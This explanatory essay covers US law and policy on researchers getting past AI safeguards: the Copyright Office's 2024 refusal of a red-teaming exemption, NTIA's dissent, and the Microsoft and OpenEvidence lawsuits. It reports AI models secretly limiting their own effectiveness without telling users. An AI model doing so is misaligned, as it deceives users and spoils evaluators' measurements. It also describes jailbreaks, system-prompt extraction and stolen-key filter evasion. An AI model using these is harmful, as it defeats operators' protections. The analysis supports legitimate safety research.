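# Must AI developers' technical safeguards yield to research, red-teaming and audit?

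## What AI safeguards block, and three ways they could be made to yield

Companies that offer large AI models to the public protect them with technical safeguards. They check accounts to control who may use the model and cap requests to control how much. Filters block some questions and answers, training makes the model decline others, and computer security keeps outsiders from copying it. Developers build these safeguards to prevent misuse, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for ordinary business reasons. The cap on requests, for example, slows attackers and also shares out scarce computing capacity.

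The same barriers stop people who want to examine a model for good reasons. Someone testing whether a chatbot will write racist abuse has to ask it for some, and the request looks the same whoever sends it. Several bodies of law bear on whether the safeguard must then yield, but none settles the question. Copyright law protects technical locks, with exceptions. Hacking laws punish unauthorized access. Some developers have promised not to sue certain testers, and the European Union gives regulators, and in some settings researchers, a right to demand access. "Yielding" does not mean the same thing in all of these cases, and overlooking this causes much confusion.

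### The safeguards, layer by layer

Most of the conflict arises over hosted services, where the model runs on the developer's own computers and people use it over the internet. Users therefore never hold a copy of the model, and every request passes through any safeguards the developer has added.

The first safeguard a user meets is the account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four providers (Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) and found that all four limit use to identified, authorised customers. OpenAI sorts its customers into six tiers, largely by how much they have paid, and limits free use to a list of supported countries. Some work requires further checks. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton) compares Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to the identity checks that banks run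 on new customers. Under the program, offensive security research, which means practising attacks to find weaknesses, has to come from a verified person tied to an organisation. That can shut out a tester who works alone, or one who wants to see how the model responds to an unidentified user.

Rate limits cap the number of requests, or the amount of text, that an account can send in a given time. According to Ansari's figures, Anthropic's Tier 1 allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), while Tier 4 allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. A tester looking for a rare failure might want to send 100,000 prompts of 3,000 tokens each, which would take half an hour at the Tier 4 ceiling but about a week in Tier 1. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability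 Evaluations*, warn that rate limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Testers with enough money can probably avoid much of this problem, so for them rate limits are a weaker barrier than the others.

Filters are separate programs that inspect the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block or alter whatever breaks the provider's policy. Providers build them differently. Google lets customers set the threshold for four categories (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content) but fixes its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and sends the customer's software a signal when a refusal has cut an answer short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high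 rate. It therefore matters in practice what a model would do once its filter has failed, and a tester who never gets past the filter cannot find out.

Developers also put hidden instructions, called the "system prompt", before conversations, and they train models to refuse certain requests even without a filter. When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the tester therefore often does not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or was following an instruction not to answer. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can read the system prompt has a better chance of telling which. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders also struggle to work out whether a moderation filter caught the request, the model abstained, or the user interface cut the answer off.

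A hidden safeguard does more damage to a test than a plain refusal. In June 2026 the blogger Willison (2026), quoting a report in WIRED, described a passage in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Fable and Mythos models. According to the passage, the models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit their own effectiveness without telling the user. Anyone who tested the models on such requests without having read the passage could have mistaken the reduced performance for the real one. After an outcry Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the safeguard visible in Fable 5. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, objected that a developer permanently loses its users' trust through silent manipulation.

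The last safeguards protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model with no account and no limit on requests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls it a clear priority to know how well developers protect unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The same protection prevents testers from doing work that requires the weights, such as tracing how the model represents a subject or retraining it slightly to see which abilities come back.

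### Who wants access, and how deep it has to go

Bommasani and colleagues sort testers into three groups. First parties are developers testing their own models, second parties are contractors working for them, and third parties are independent. Thousands of people are willing to do third-party testing, and they have a range of backgrounds that no company team can match, but they have the least bargaining power.

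Testers need different things depending on their job. An academic doing trustworthiness research (good-faith testing for bias, harmful output and other flaws that are not classic security holes) can often use an ordinary account, as long as it stays open and the model does not change during the study. A security tester needs the model to handle hostile-looking code without refusing. Red-teamers try to make a system fail or misbehave so they can report how, which involves routinely sending forbidden requests. An auditor assesses a developer's systems or practices against stated criteria, sometimes hired by the developer, and may need internal documents as much as access to the model. A regulator needs evidence good enough to act on, including evidence the developer would prefer not to share.

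Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by depth, using terms from software testing. *Black-box* access means sending prompts and reading answers, as any customer does. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which a tester might otherwise have to estimate by asking the same question hundreds of times. *White-box* access means full access to the system, including the weights and the internal signals as the model processes a prompt, and the freedom to retrain it. *Outside-the-box* access means access to code, training data, documentation and the findings of the developer's own tests. Anything beyond black-box access is deeper access.

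Versions with the safeguards switched off are hard to place on this scale. A developer can give a tester a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or turn off the filters for a single account. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access because the tester still only writes prompts and reads answers, but ordinary customers get neither. A tester needs the safeguards on to measure how well they hold, and off to measure how much harm the model could do if they failed.

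Researchers disagree about how deep an audit has to go, though less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own rules) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Black-box testers also can't study a filter separately from the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the outputs reflect how the system would behave in practice and because it carries less risk than deeper access. These positions can both be right, since black-box access could be the minimum for an informative audit and still be too limited to find jailbreaks and backdoors reliably.

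Deeper access carries real risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to assist a cyberattack. Like Casper and colleagues, they propose letting testers run deep analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A tester who claims deeper access is therefore not necessarily claiming a copy of the model. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models as calling for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

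### Why downloadable models raise the question less

Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A tester who runs such a model on her own machine faces no account checks or rate limits, and the developer has no account to close. Ansari treats local use as the point where platform controls stop being effective. Refusals trained into the model remain after download, but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with little compute.

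Researchers have gone to the models that are easiest to test. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that outside red-teaming clustered on OpenAI's models, because they were so widely used, and on Meta's downloadable Llama models, because testers could work on them locally without risking their accounts. In July 2026, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* reported that security researchers were leaving locked-down American models for open ones, some of them Chinese.

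The question still matters for these downloadable models, but less. Their users remain bound by a licence, and Llama 2's ended a user's rights if the model's outputs were involved in intellectual-property litigation. Studying a downloadable model also reveals little about the filters and hidden instructions of a hosted service with many millions of users, and the public often has most reason to care about how that service behaves.

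### Five obstacles that are easy to confuse

When a tester says that a safeguard "blocks" her work, the obstacle may be the contract, the account, copyright, hacking law or the absence of something she needs. Removing one obstacle often leaves the others in place.

Contract comes up most often. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief on seven major developers, found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers, and that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. Bommasani and colleagues also write that most major models are available to the public in some form, but evaluators lack permission to test them.

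Developers usually enforce the contract by closing accounts, which does not require a court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe in detail, an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing works. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which quickly cost him hundreds of dollars. A researcher who depends on the same account for other projects risks losing those too.

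Copyright law also bans circumvention, which means avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling a technological protection measure (TPM) without the rightholder's authority. A TPM is a technical lock on a protected work, such as encryption or a password gate. The US ban is in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and it is far from obvious that a chatbot's content filter is a TPM. Liability under hacking law depends on permission to use the computer, not on whether anything on it is under copyright. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, people who access a computer without authorisation can be sued as well as prosecuted.

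A tester can lack access without any prohibition, because the developer does not offer the weights, internal documents or unfiltered version the tester needs. Even invited evaluators run into this. In December 2026, Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had complained that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's evaluation to one part of a single model's training, which an OpenAI employee described as that model's full training history.

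### Immunity, toleration and a duty to open

*Immunity* means that a tester who gets past a safeguard is not liable for doing so. It always covers a particular party's claims under a particular rule. A developer's promise not to sue binds only that developer, and Longpre and colleagues stress that it does not protect testers from criminal liability. An exemption, in the US copyright sense, is a three-year exception to the ban on circumvention. It removes liability under that ban but not under contract or hacking law.

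*Toleration* means that the developer may not close the tester's account or otherwise retaliate. The filters and refusals stay on, and she can keep trying to get past them, though she may fail. Longpre and colleagues ask companies for both a legal safe harbour, which protects testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects them from suspension, because a promise not to sue does not stop a company from suspending an account.

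Toleration is the harder promise to keep because the developer has to tell researchers from attackers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes biologists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. The company closed their accounts although it could not establish whether their intent was benign. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. Either would help a virologist with an honest project, but not obviously one who had hidden what the project was.

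*A duty to open* requires the developer to supply access, which could mean an account, a set of documents, a version with the filters off or, at the extreme, the weights. This requires more of a company than restraint, and someone has to decide who qualifies and how much access they get. The European Commission has a power of this kind over general-purpose models. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its enforcement, including access to models, began on 2 August 2026. Such a duty can also make immunity partly redundant, because a tester who uses the supplied access within its terms is acting with the developer's authority.

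Immunity can exist without the other two. Supporters of a copyright exemption for AI trustworthiness research told the US Copyright Office that revocable accounts, rate limits and algorithmic safeguards were obstructing their work. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the exemption because she found that the platforms' terms of service and their enforcement, rather than section 1201, restricted the research. If the exemption had been granted, a researcher could get a chatbot to produce the biased answers she is studying without risking liability under section 1201. The company could still close her account that afternoon for breach of its terms, and she would have no right to a new account or to see the weights.

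## The US Copyright Office's refusal of an AI research exemption

Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law in 1998 because it feared digital technology would let people copy films, music and software perfectly and on a vast scale. The section can make it illegal to break a digital lock even when the use that follows is lawful. For example, a lecturer may show a short film clip in class, but she may not decrypt the disc to get the clip without an exemption. AI researchers feared they were in the same position. Asking a chatbot for a racist answer probably infringes nobody's copyright, but bypassing the safeguard that blocks the answer might violate section 1201.

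### How section 1201 works

The ban on circumvention protects only a TPM that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and the technical meaning of that phrase later decided much of the AI case. In its ordinary operation, the TPM must require the user to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the rightholder's authority, to gain access to the work. A password prompt clearly qualifies, because the user has to enter information (the password) and the rightholder decides who gets one.

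Exemptions cannot lift the separate bans on trafficking, which means making, selling or otherwise supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention. A researcher with an exemption may break a digital lock herself, but the exemption gives her no right to publish the program she used. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on each round of exemptions, sees this as a serious weakness. In its 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, the agency argued that most people who qualify for an exemption need someone else's help to use it, without which the exemption may be useless in practice.

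Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the section, including ones for libraries, law enforcement and reverse engineering. Two others sound useful to people who test AI, but neither covers trustworthiness research on a hosted service. The exception for encryption research protects someone who looks for flaws in encryption, provided that she obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, needed to break the lock for her research and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. It doesn't cover tests of a chatbot's refusals, because those are not encryption. The exception for security testing protects someone who looks for security flaws in a computer system with the authorisation of its owner or operator. A racist answer is not a security flaw in the usual sense, and the operator who would have to authorise the test is also the company whose terms forbid it.

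Every three years, a rulemaking can exempt lawful uses that these exceptions miss. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects petitions and evidence, consults NTIA and makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the first round in 2000 produced two exemptions, while in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen. One of these protects good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device the program is on, or have authorisation from the system's owner or operator, and must work in an environment designed to avoid harm.

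Anyone who asks for an exemption must prove four things on the balance of the evidence. The class must include copyrighted works. The planned use must be likely to be lawful, and the Register does not give petitioners the benefit of the doubt about that. The ban on circumvention must be the cause of their difficulty, rather than market trends or anything else. The ban must also be doing real harm, or be more likely than not to do so within three years. Mere inconvenience or a few individual cases are not enough.

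To judge the harm, the Register weighs five factors that Congress listed:

- the availability of copyrighted works for use
- their availability for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education
- the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship or research
- the effect of circumvention on the market for the works or on their value
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate

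The Register stressed in 2024 that refusing an exemption is not a judgment on whether the activity is worthwhile. A petitioner can therefore persuade the Register that her research matters and still be refused.

### The petition and its opponents

The AI case began in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases. He proposed no regulatory wording, filed no opening comment and did not take part in the hearings. The Office numbered the request Class 4, and others made most of the arguments for it. They included the Hacking Policy Council, which advocates for security research, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. A group of academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, including Longpre, filed as the "Joint Academic Researchers".

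These supporters wanted a much broader exemption than Weiss had requested. Their full proposed text is in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of a meeting with the Office that August. The exemption would have covered AI systems of every kind, and testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". They took most of the conditions from the existing exemption for security research. Testers would have had to work in an environment designed to avoid harm, use what they learned mainly to make the system more trustworthy, and do nothing that helped anyone infringe copyright. They would also have remained liable under every other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

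The proposed exemption borrowed its wording from the security exemption, so it applied to a lawfully acquired device, or to a system whose owner or operator had authorised the work. That suits someone who takes apart the software in her own car, but a person who tests a hosted chatbot does not own the computer it runs on, and the operator has usually forbidden the testing. Read literally, the exemption would have excluded the researchers whose troubles its supporters described.

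Three sets of opponents filed objections: ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers; DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs and filed together; and the "Joint Creators", a group of trade associations for films, music, games and news. None was a company whose chatbot the researchers wanted to test, and their worries were partly about other products. The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the encryption on films. ACT thought that policymakers should settle questions about such a new technology, and that wider exemptions were the wrong way to do it.

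The opponents' more damaging objection was that the supporters had not shown which TPMs they needed to circumvent. The disc licensors noted that nobody seemed to want to break a password, and that bypassing a guardrail gives a user no additional access to the underlying copyrighted work. In their view and that of the Joint Creators, user agreements rather than TPMs stopped the research, and the Office has no power over those agreements.

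The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, whose lawyers prosecute hacking and piracy, unexpectedly sided with the supporters. In an April 2024 letter, the section compared research on harmful AI outputs to security research and said that the law should exempt it in a similar way. It doubted that the existing exemption covered research beyond security. It recommended that the Office clarify how that exemption applied to AI security research and consider how best to cover research on bias and other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner urged something similar in a May letter. Both letters strongly supported the policy, and the prosecutors' view carried some weight on the question of risk. But the importance of the research was never really in dispute, and the letters did not show that section 1201 was the obstacle to it.

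### Fitting the class to the evidence

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first revised the proposed class. She accepted the broad purpose of trustworthiness research. One study in the record had used nearly the same methods to test thirteen kinds of forbidden content, from hate speech to financial advice, so she saw no reason to separate bias research from other trustworthiness research. She excluded non-generative AI systems because the supporters had given no specific example of section 1201 hindering research on them.

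She also confined the class to hosted services. The supporters' complaints about accounts, rate limits and purchase restrictions all concerned those services. Their evidence weighed against including downloadable models, since researchers had chosen Meta's models because nobody could close their accounts. She assumed that the operator had not agreed to the testing, because a researcher with the operator's authorisation would not need an exemption.

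On the first requirement, the U.S. Copyright Office found that copyright probably protects at least some of the programs in a generative AI system, including the interface, the software that adds text to the user's prompt, the filters and the program that counts usage. It was less clear whether a tester gets access to any of them. Nobody had settled whether copyright protects a trained model, and users of a hosted service may never reach the model because other programs sit between them and the model. The Register called the evidence on this thin and left the point open.

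The Register of Copyrights sided with the researchers on whether their research was lawful. US copyright law allows "fair use" of a protected work without permission, and courts judge it on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on the work's market. The supporters argued that they studied functional software for a purpose quite unlike its own, would need to reproduce very little of it, and would not produce a rival chatbot. The Register concluded that all four factors would favour them if the research copied anything protected at all.

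### Accounts, rate limits and guardrails

Of the safeguards at issue, account checks were the most like a lock. The Register described systems that verify a user's credentials as a textbook case of access control, and hacking into one could well violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening accounts while intending to break the terms of service, or opening new accounts or borrowing a colleague's after a suspension. In each case the login system receives valid credentials and works as intended. Most federal district courts that have considered the point hold that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user has no permission. The Register agreed, but added that she was not approving the conduct.

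A rate limit does not fit the definition of an access control either, because users do not have to supply information or complete a process; they only have to limit how often they send requests. The Register observed that researchers who space out their requests are complying with the limit, and that OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do this. The supporters had also mentioned connecting from changing network addresses, which looks more like evasion. The Register had little evidence on this method and relied on a single district court decision about a website that had blocked some routes to its service and left others open. Her conclusion about rate limits is therefore firmer for testers who slow down than for testers who change their network addresses.

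The hardest question was about guardrails, meaning filters, system prompts and trained refusals. In the Register's view, none of these requires a key, because any user can type any request, and an almost endless variety of requests will get through the filters and produce an answer. She also noted that the line between what guardrails allow and what they block is blurred. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of undisguised phishing-related content. In another, based on 200 requests, a filtering tool blocked 97–99% of harmful requests but also 2–5% of helpful ones.

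Even if guardrails were access controls, she did not think that adversarial prompting, or jailbreaking, circumvented them. The system processes a jailbreak like any other request. The filters still run and the trained weights don't change, so the tester defeats the safeguard's purpose without disabling it. If the company then punishes the tester, it does so based on its interpretation of its own terms. The supporters had also briefly raised fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but the study they cited found that even harmless data can do this by accident, and a measure that wears off in ordinary use is unlikely to count as an effective control.

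The Register's reading is open to argument. The legal definition of circumvention includes avoiding and bypassing a measure as well as removing one, and the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers had relied on those words in August. Someone who rewords a request to get past a filter could be said to have avoided it in the ordinary sense of the word. The Register's argument is stronger for trained refusals, because there is no separate measure to bypass. For filters, the disc licensors had probably made the better point. A filter controls which answers come out, and a racist paragraph that the model would write on request is not a copyrighted work to which the developer has restricted access.

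### Why causation failed

The supporters also had to show that they could lawfully have reached what they needed if section 1201 did not exist. They could not, because a hosted service belongs to someone else. The academics complained that companies refused to sell extra usage, changed or withdrew models in the middle of a study, and hid outputs they had previously shown. An exemption would have changed none of this. The supporters themselves cited the paper in which Longpre and colleagues concede that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

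The individual cases had the same gap. In *Masterkey*, a study of adversarial prompts, the researchers ran only a small experiment on Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot. They left it out of their main tests partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that account controls and rate limits had hindered them, but the researchers never said they could have got past those controls and had held back for fear of the law.

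The other main case was the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended. He opened two more accounts and finished his project. Midjourney banned those accounts too, and changed its terms to warn that people who tried to violate intellectual property rights might face legal action. The supporters read this as a legal threat against research. The Register thought the warning was vague and not aimed at him, and she found no sign that the company had raised section 1201 over the new accounts. She also gave little weight to the claim that such suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars, because the researchers who made it cited no evidence and did not compare the sum with a normal research budget.

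The remaining argument was that the law has a "chilling effect", meaning that researchers give up lawful work because they fear liability. More than 350 researchers and professionals had signed an open letter about legal risk. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers argued that the Office had never required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier rounds. The Register agreed that such proof was not essential. But because she doubted that anyone could win a section 1201 claim over this conduct, she wanted at least one concrete example of research that the section had deterred, and the supporters had none.

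She also pointed to published tests of ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard that had apparently gone ahead without trouble. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because published studies can't show how many others might have been abandoned on a lawyer's advice. Still, the supporters had most of a year to ask several hundred signatories for examples, and a specific account from one researcher might have made a difference.

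After that, the five factors added little. The first three counted against the exemption because it would not have made any more works available for research or teaching. The fourth, the effect on the market, was neutral. Under the last, open-ended factor, the Register raised a new concern that exempting conduct that was already lawful might lead people to conclude that the same conduct was illegal for everyone outside the exemption.

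### NTIA's dissent

NTIA supported the exemption in a letter sent on 24 September 2024, about three weeks before the Register made her recommendation, but it agreed with her that account requirements and rate limits were not access controls in the cases the supporters described. It warned that if opening a new account after a suspension counted as circumvention, users of any online service could be liable for doing so, possibly under criminal law.

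The disagreement was about guardrails, and hidden system prompts in particular. A system prompt is written text, so copyright may protect it, and developers may train a model not to reveal it. NTIA reasoned that a researcher who tricks the model into printing the prompt has bypassed a safeguard to reach a protected work. On this view, at least some adversarial prompting is circumvention, so the researchers needed an exemption.

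The example is a good one because it identifies a particular work that the safeguard keeps from the user, which the rest of the supporters' case did not. The Register replied briefly, referring back to her general finding that adversarial prompts, as the record described them, are unlikely to be circumvention. She did not separately discuss a safeguard that protects a text. This is the part of her reading that a court could most easily reject, but it concerns a small part of the research. Most people who test a chatbot for bias want to see its answers and don't need to extract its instructions.

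NTIA also found that the chilling effect was real. In its view, a contract forbidding the research did not show that section 1201 was harmless, because the consequences of breaking a contract may be much milder than those of violating section 1201, and a researcher might risk the first but not the second. The Register had accepted a similar argument about security research in 2021. This is a fair answer to the claim that contracts alone were to blame, but it assumes that researchers faced a real risk under section 1201, and NTIA had just argued that they did not for accounts and rate limits. NTIA replied that uncertainty alone can frighten people, so it asked the Register, as the supporters had, to state plainly which safeguards fall outside the section. The Register repeated that nobody had named any research that the section had stopped.

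NTIA had seen the flaw in the supporters' text and proposed to remove it by dropping the requirement that the researcher own the device or have the operator's authorisation. The Register called this a dramatic expansion. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had acquired or could lawfully use, while this one would have applied mainly to other people's servers, which the researchers had no legal right to enter. Before going that far, she would have had to consider the risk of abuse, whether companies could keep offering free or cheap services to the public, and the cost to those companies, which may be considerable when testers send many requests.

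She did not need to decide any of this, but it is the part of her analysis closest to the question of whether a safeguard should yield. Her concern about cost has some force, though it would be stronger if the exemption had required companies to give testers access. NTIA's version would only have removed one kind of liability.

As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to include some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased output might be a security flaw. The Register declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and the evidence might not have supported an expansion. Most of these researchers would not have qualified anyway, because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation.

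### A favourable reading but no exemption

The Librarian of Congress's final rule, published on 28 October 2024, contained no exemption for AI trustworthiness research. But the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian on section 1201, had concluded after a detailed analysis that the section probably does not cover most of the researchers' work.

If prompting a chatbot is not circumvention at all, researchers are in some ways better off than they would have been with the exemption. The exemption would have protected only good-faith researchers, for three years, and left the trafficking bans in place. Without circumvention, the protection has no expiry date, and a program that writes such prompts is presumably not a circumvention tool either. Researchers also do not have to prove their good faith, so people with bad motives are protected too.

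The Register's reading of the statute gives testers less security than an exemption would, because courts do not have to follow it and she repeatedly limited it to the record before her. A developer could still sue a tester under section 1201, and the tester would then have to pay a lawyer to argue a point that an exemption would have settled. The reading also covers only hosted generative systems and the conduct that the exemption's supporters described. It would not help someone who broke into a login system, and it does not address safeguards on a model that runs on the tester's own machine.

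### The 2026–27 round

The Register had invited the researchers to come back with better evidence, and a new round is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office opened it in June 2026 with a notice of inquiry, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026, Docket No. 2026-4). Petitions were due by 24 August. On 28 October the Office issued a notice of proposed rulemaking that grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes.

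The U.S. Copyright Office's overview of the round, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), identifies by number the subject of only one of the ten classes (Class 8, on repair), so it remains unconfirmed whether any class covers AI research. If none does, the researchers' next regular opportunity would be the following round, which should end in 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

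The exemption for good-faith security research looks likely to be renewed, which would keep it in force from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among the exemptions that people asked to keep, and the Register intends to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices. But the Office renews exemptions only as they stand and treats any request to change the wording as a new petition, so renewal will not extend the exemption to bias research or to systems whose operators refuse permission.

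To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, supporters would need to show that a researcher had dropped a project because of section 1201, or that a developer had invoked the section against a tester. Changes in the safeguards might also help. When a developer reserves certain abilities for users whose identity it has verified, as Anthropic does for some cybersecurity work, access depends on a credential. That arrangement fits the Register's description of a lock better than a filter that anyone can prompt does.

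It is also uncertain who will make the next recommendation. The Trump administration tried to remove Perlmutter in May 2025, shortly after her Office released a draft report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. According to Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026), the Supreme Court refused on 30 June 2026 to suspend a lower court's order that lets her stay while the litigation continues. That litigation concerns the President's authority to displace her, since the Librarian of Congress has the power to appoint and remove the Register, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a bill, H.R. 6028, on who controls the Office.

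## Lawsuits that treat AI safeguards as protected locks

In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights doubted that anyone could win a section 1201 claim over the ways researchers test chatbots. Within four months of the final rule, two companies had alleged in federal court that defendants violated that section by bypassing an AI system's safeguards or trying to. Microsoft sued an alleged criminal network, and OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a competitor. Some of their arguments would also apply to researchers, though neither company sued one.

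### Stolen keys to Microsoft's hosted models

Microsoft filed its suit in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the company sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201, trademark law and racketeering law, and brought two claims under Virginia law. Two months later, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam.

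Microsoft alleges that the group stole API keys from several of its customers. An API key is a long random string that a customer's software sends with each request to prove that it comes from a paying account. The defendants allegedly used the keys and custom software to make thousands of harmful images with Microsoft's hosted versions of OpenAI's models, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft also said in a blog post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), that the group had resold access.

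Microsoft's main "lock" was the system that checks the keys. In its complaint, Microsoft closely followed the wording of the statute, alleging that the system, in its ordinary operation, requires authenticating information, applied with Microsoft's authority, before anyone reaches the software. That software, including the programs that route and process requests, was the copyrighted work behind the lock.

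Microsoft also treated its content filters as a lock, and this theory matters more to testers. The picture someone obtains by getting past a filter isn't Microsoft's copyrighted work, but Microsoft argued that the defendants also gained access to parts of its software that the filters would otherwise have denied them. If that is right, almost any forbidden request that succeeds on a hosted service gives access to a protected work, because every request runs the provider's software.

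Microsoft brought the same circumvention claim against three alleged users who did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. Such a claim does not depend on what the intruder did next. Microsoft asked for its actual losses or between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It also brought a trafficking claim against the people who allegedly supplied the tools.

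The suit had some early practical effect. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reported that a website and a code repository had gone offline. Microsoft dropped its claims against one defendant, in Illinois, to avoid complicating any criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled on the section 1201 claims.

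### Prompts aimed at a hidden system prompt

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal company with a similar product, and Pathway's chief medical officer. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in Massachusetts, also includes claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201, contract law and the state's unfair competition law.

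The company alleged that the officer opened an account using a real Florida health worker's professional identification number, then sent dozens of prompts designed to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The company said it had several layers of access control: the identification number, passwords, account bans, and the defences and refusals built into the platform. It listed its source code, its other software and the chatbot's answers as the protected works.

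The answers were a poor choice because a chatbot wrote them, and US copyright law generally protects only what a human author has created. The system prompt was a better candidate, since people presumably wrote it. The case could therefore have tested the argument NTIA had made a few months earlier, that tricking a model into printing its hidden instructions is circumvention.

Pathway denied obtaining anything. In Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the company's lawyers described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. They said the officer was a Canadian doctor who had no American identification number and had registered under his own name. They added that OpenEvidence's staff had used invalid numbers to try Pathway's product. Before the suit, Pathway had called the prompts benign and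 said it had sent them in good faith.

OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's products, and compared this to a soda maker buying a rival's drink to taste it. It said that prompts seeking the hidden instructions were more like sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. That distinction would allow most bias research, because it studies what the chatbot tells its users, but would not protect a tester who needs the system prompt to find out why the chatbot refuses a request.

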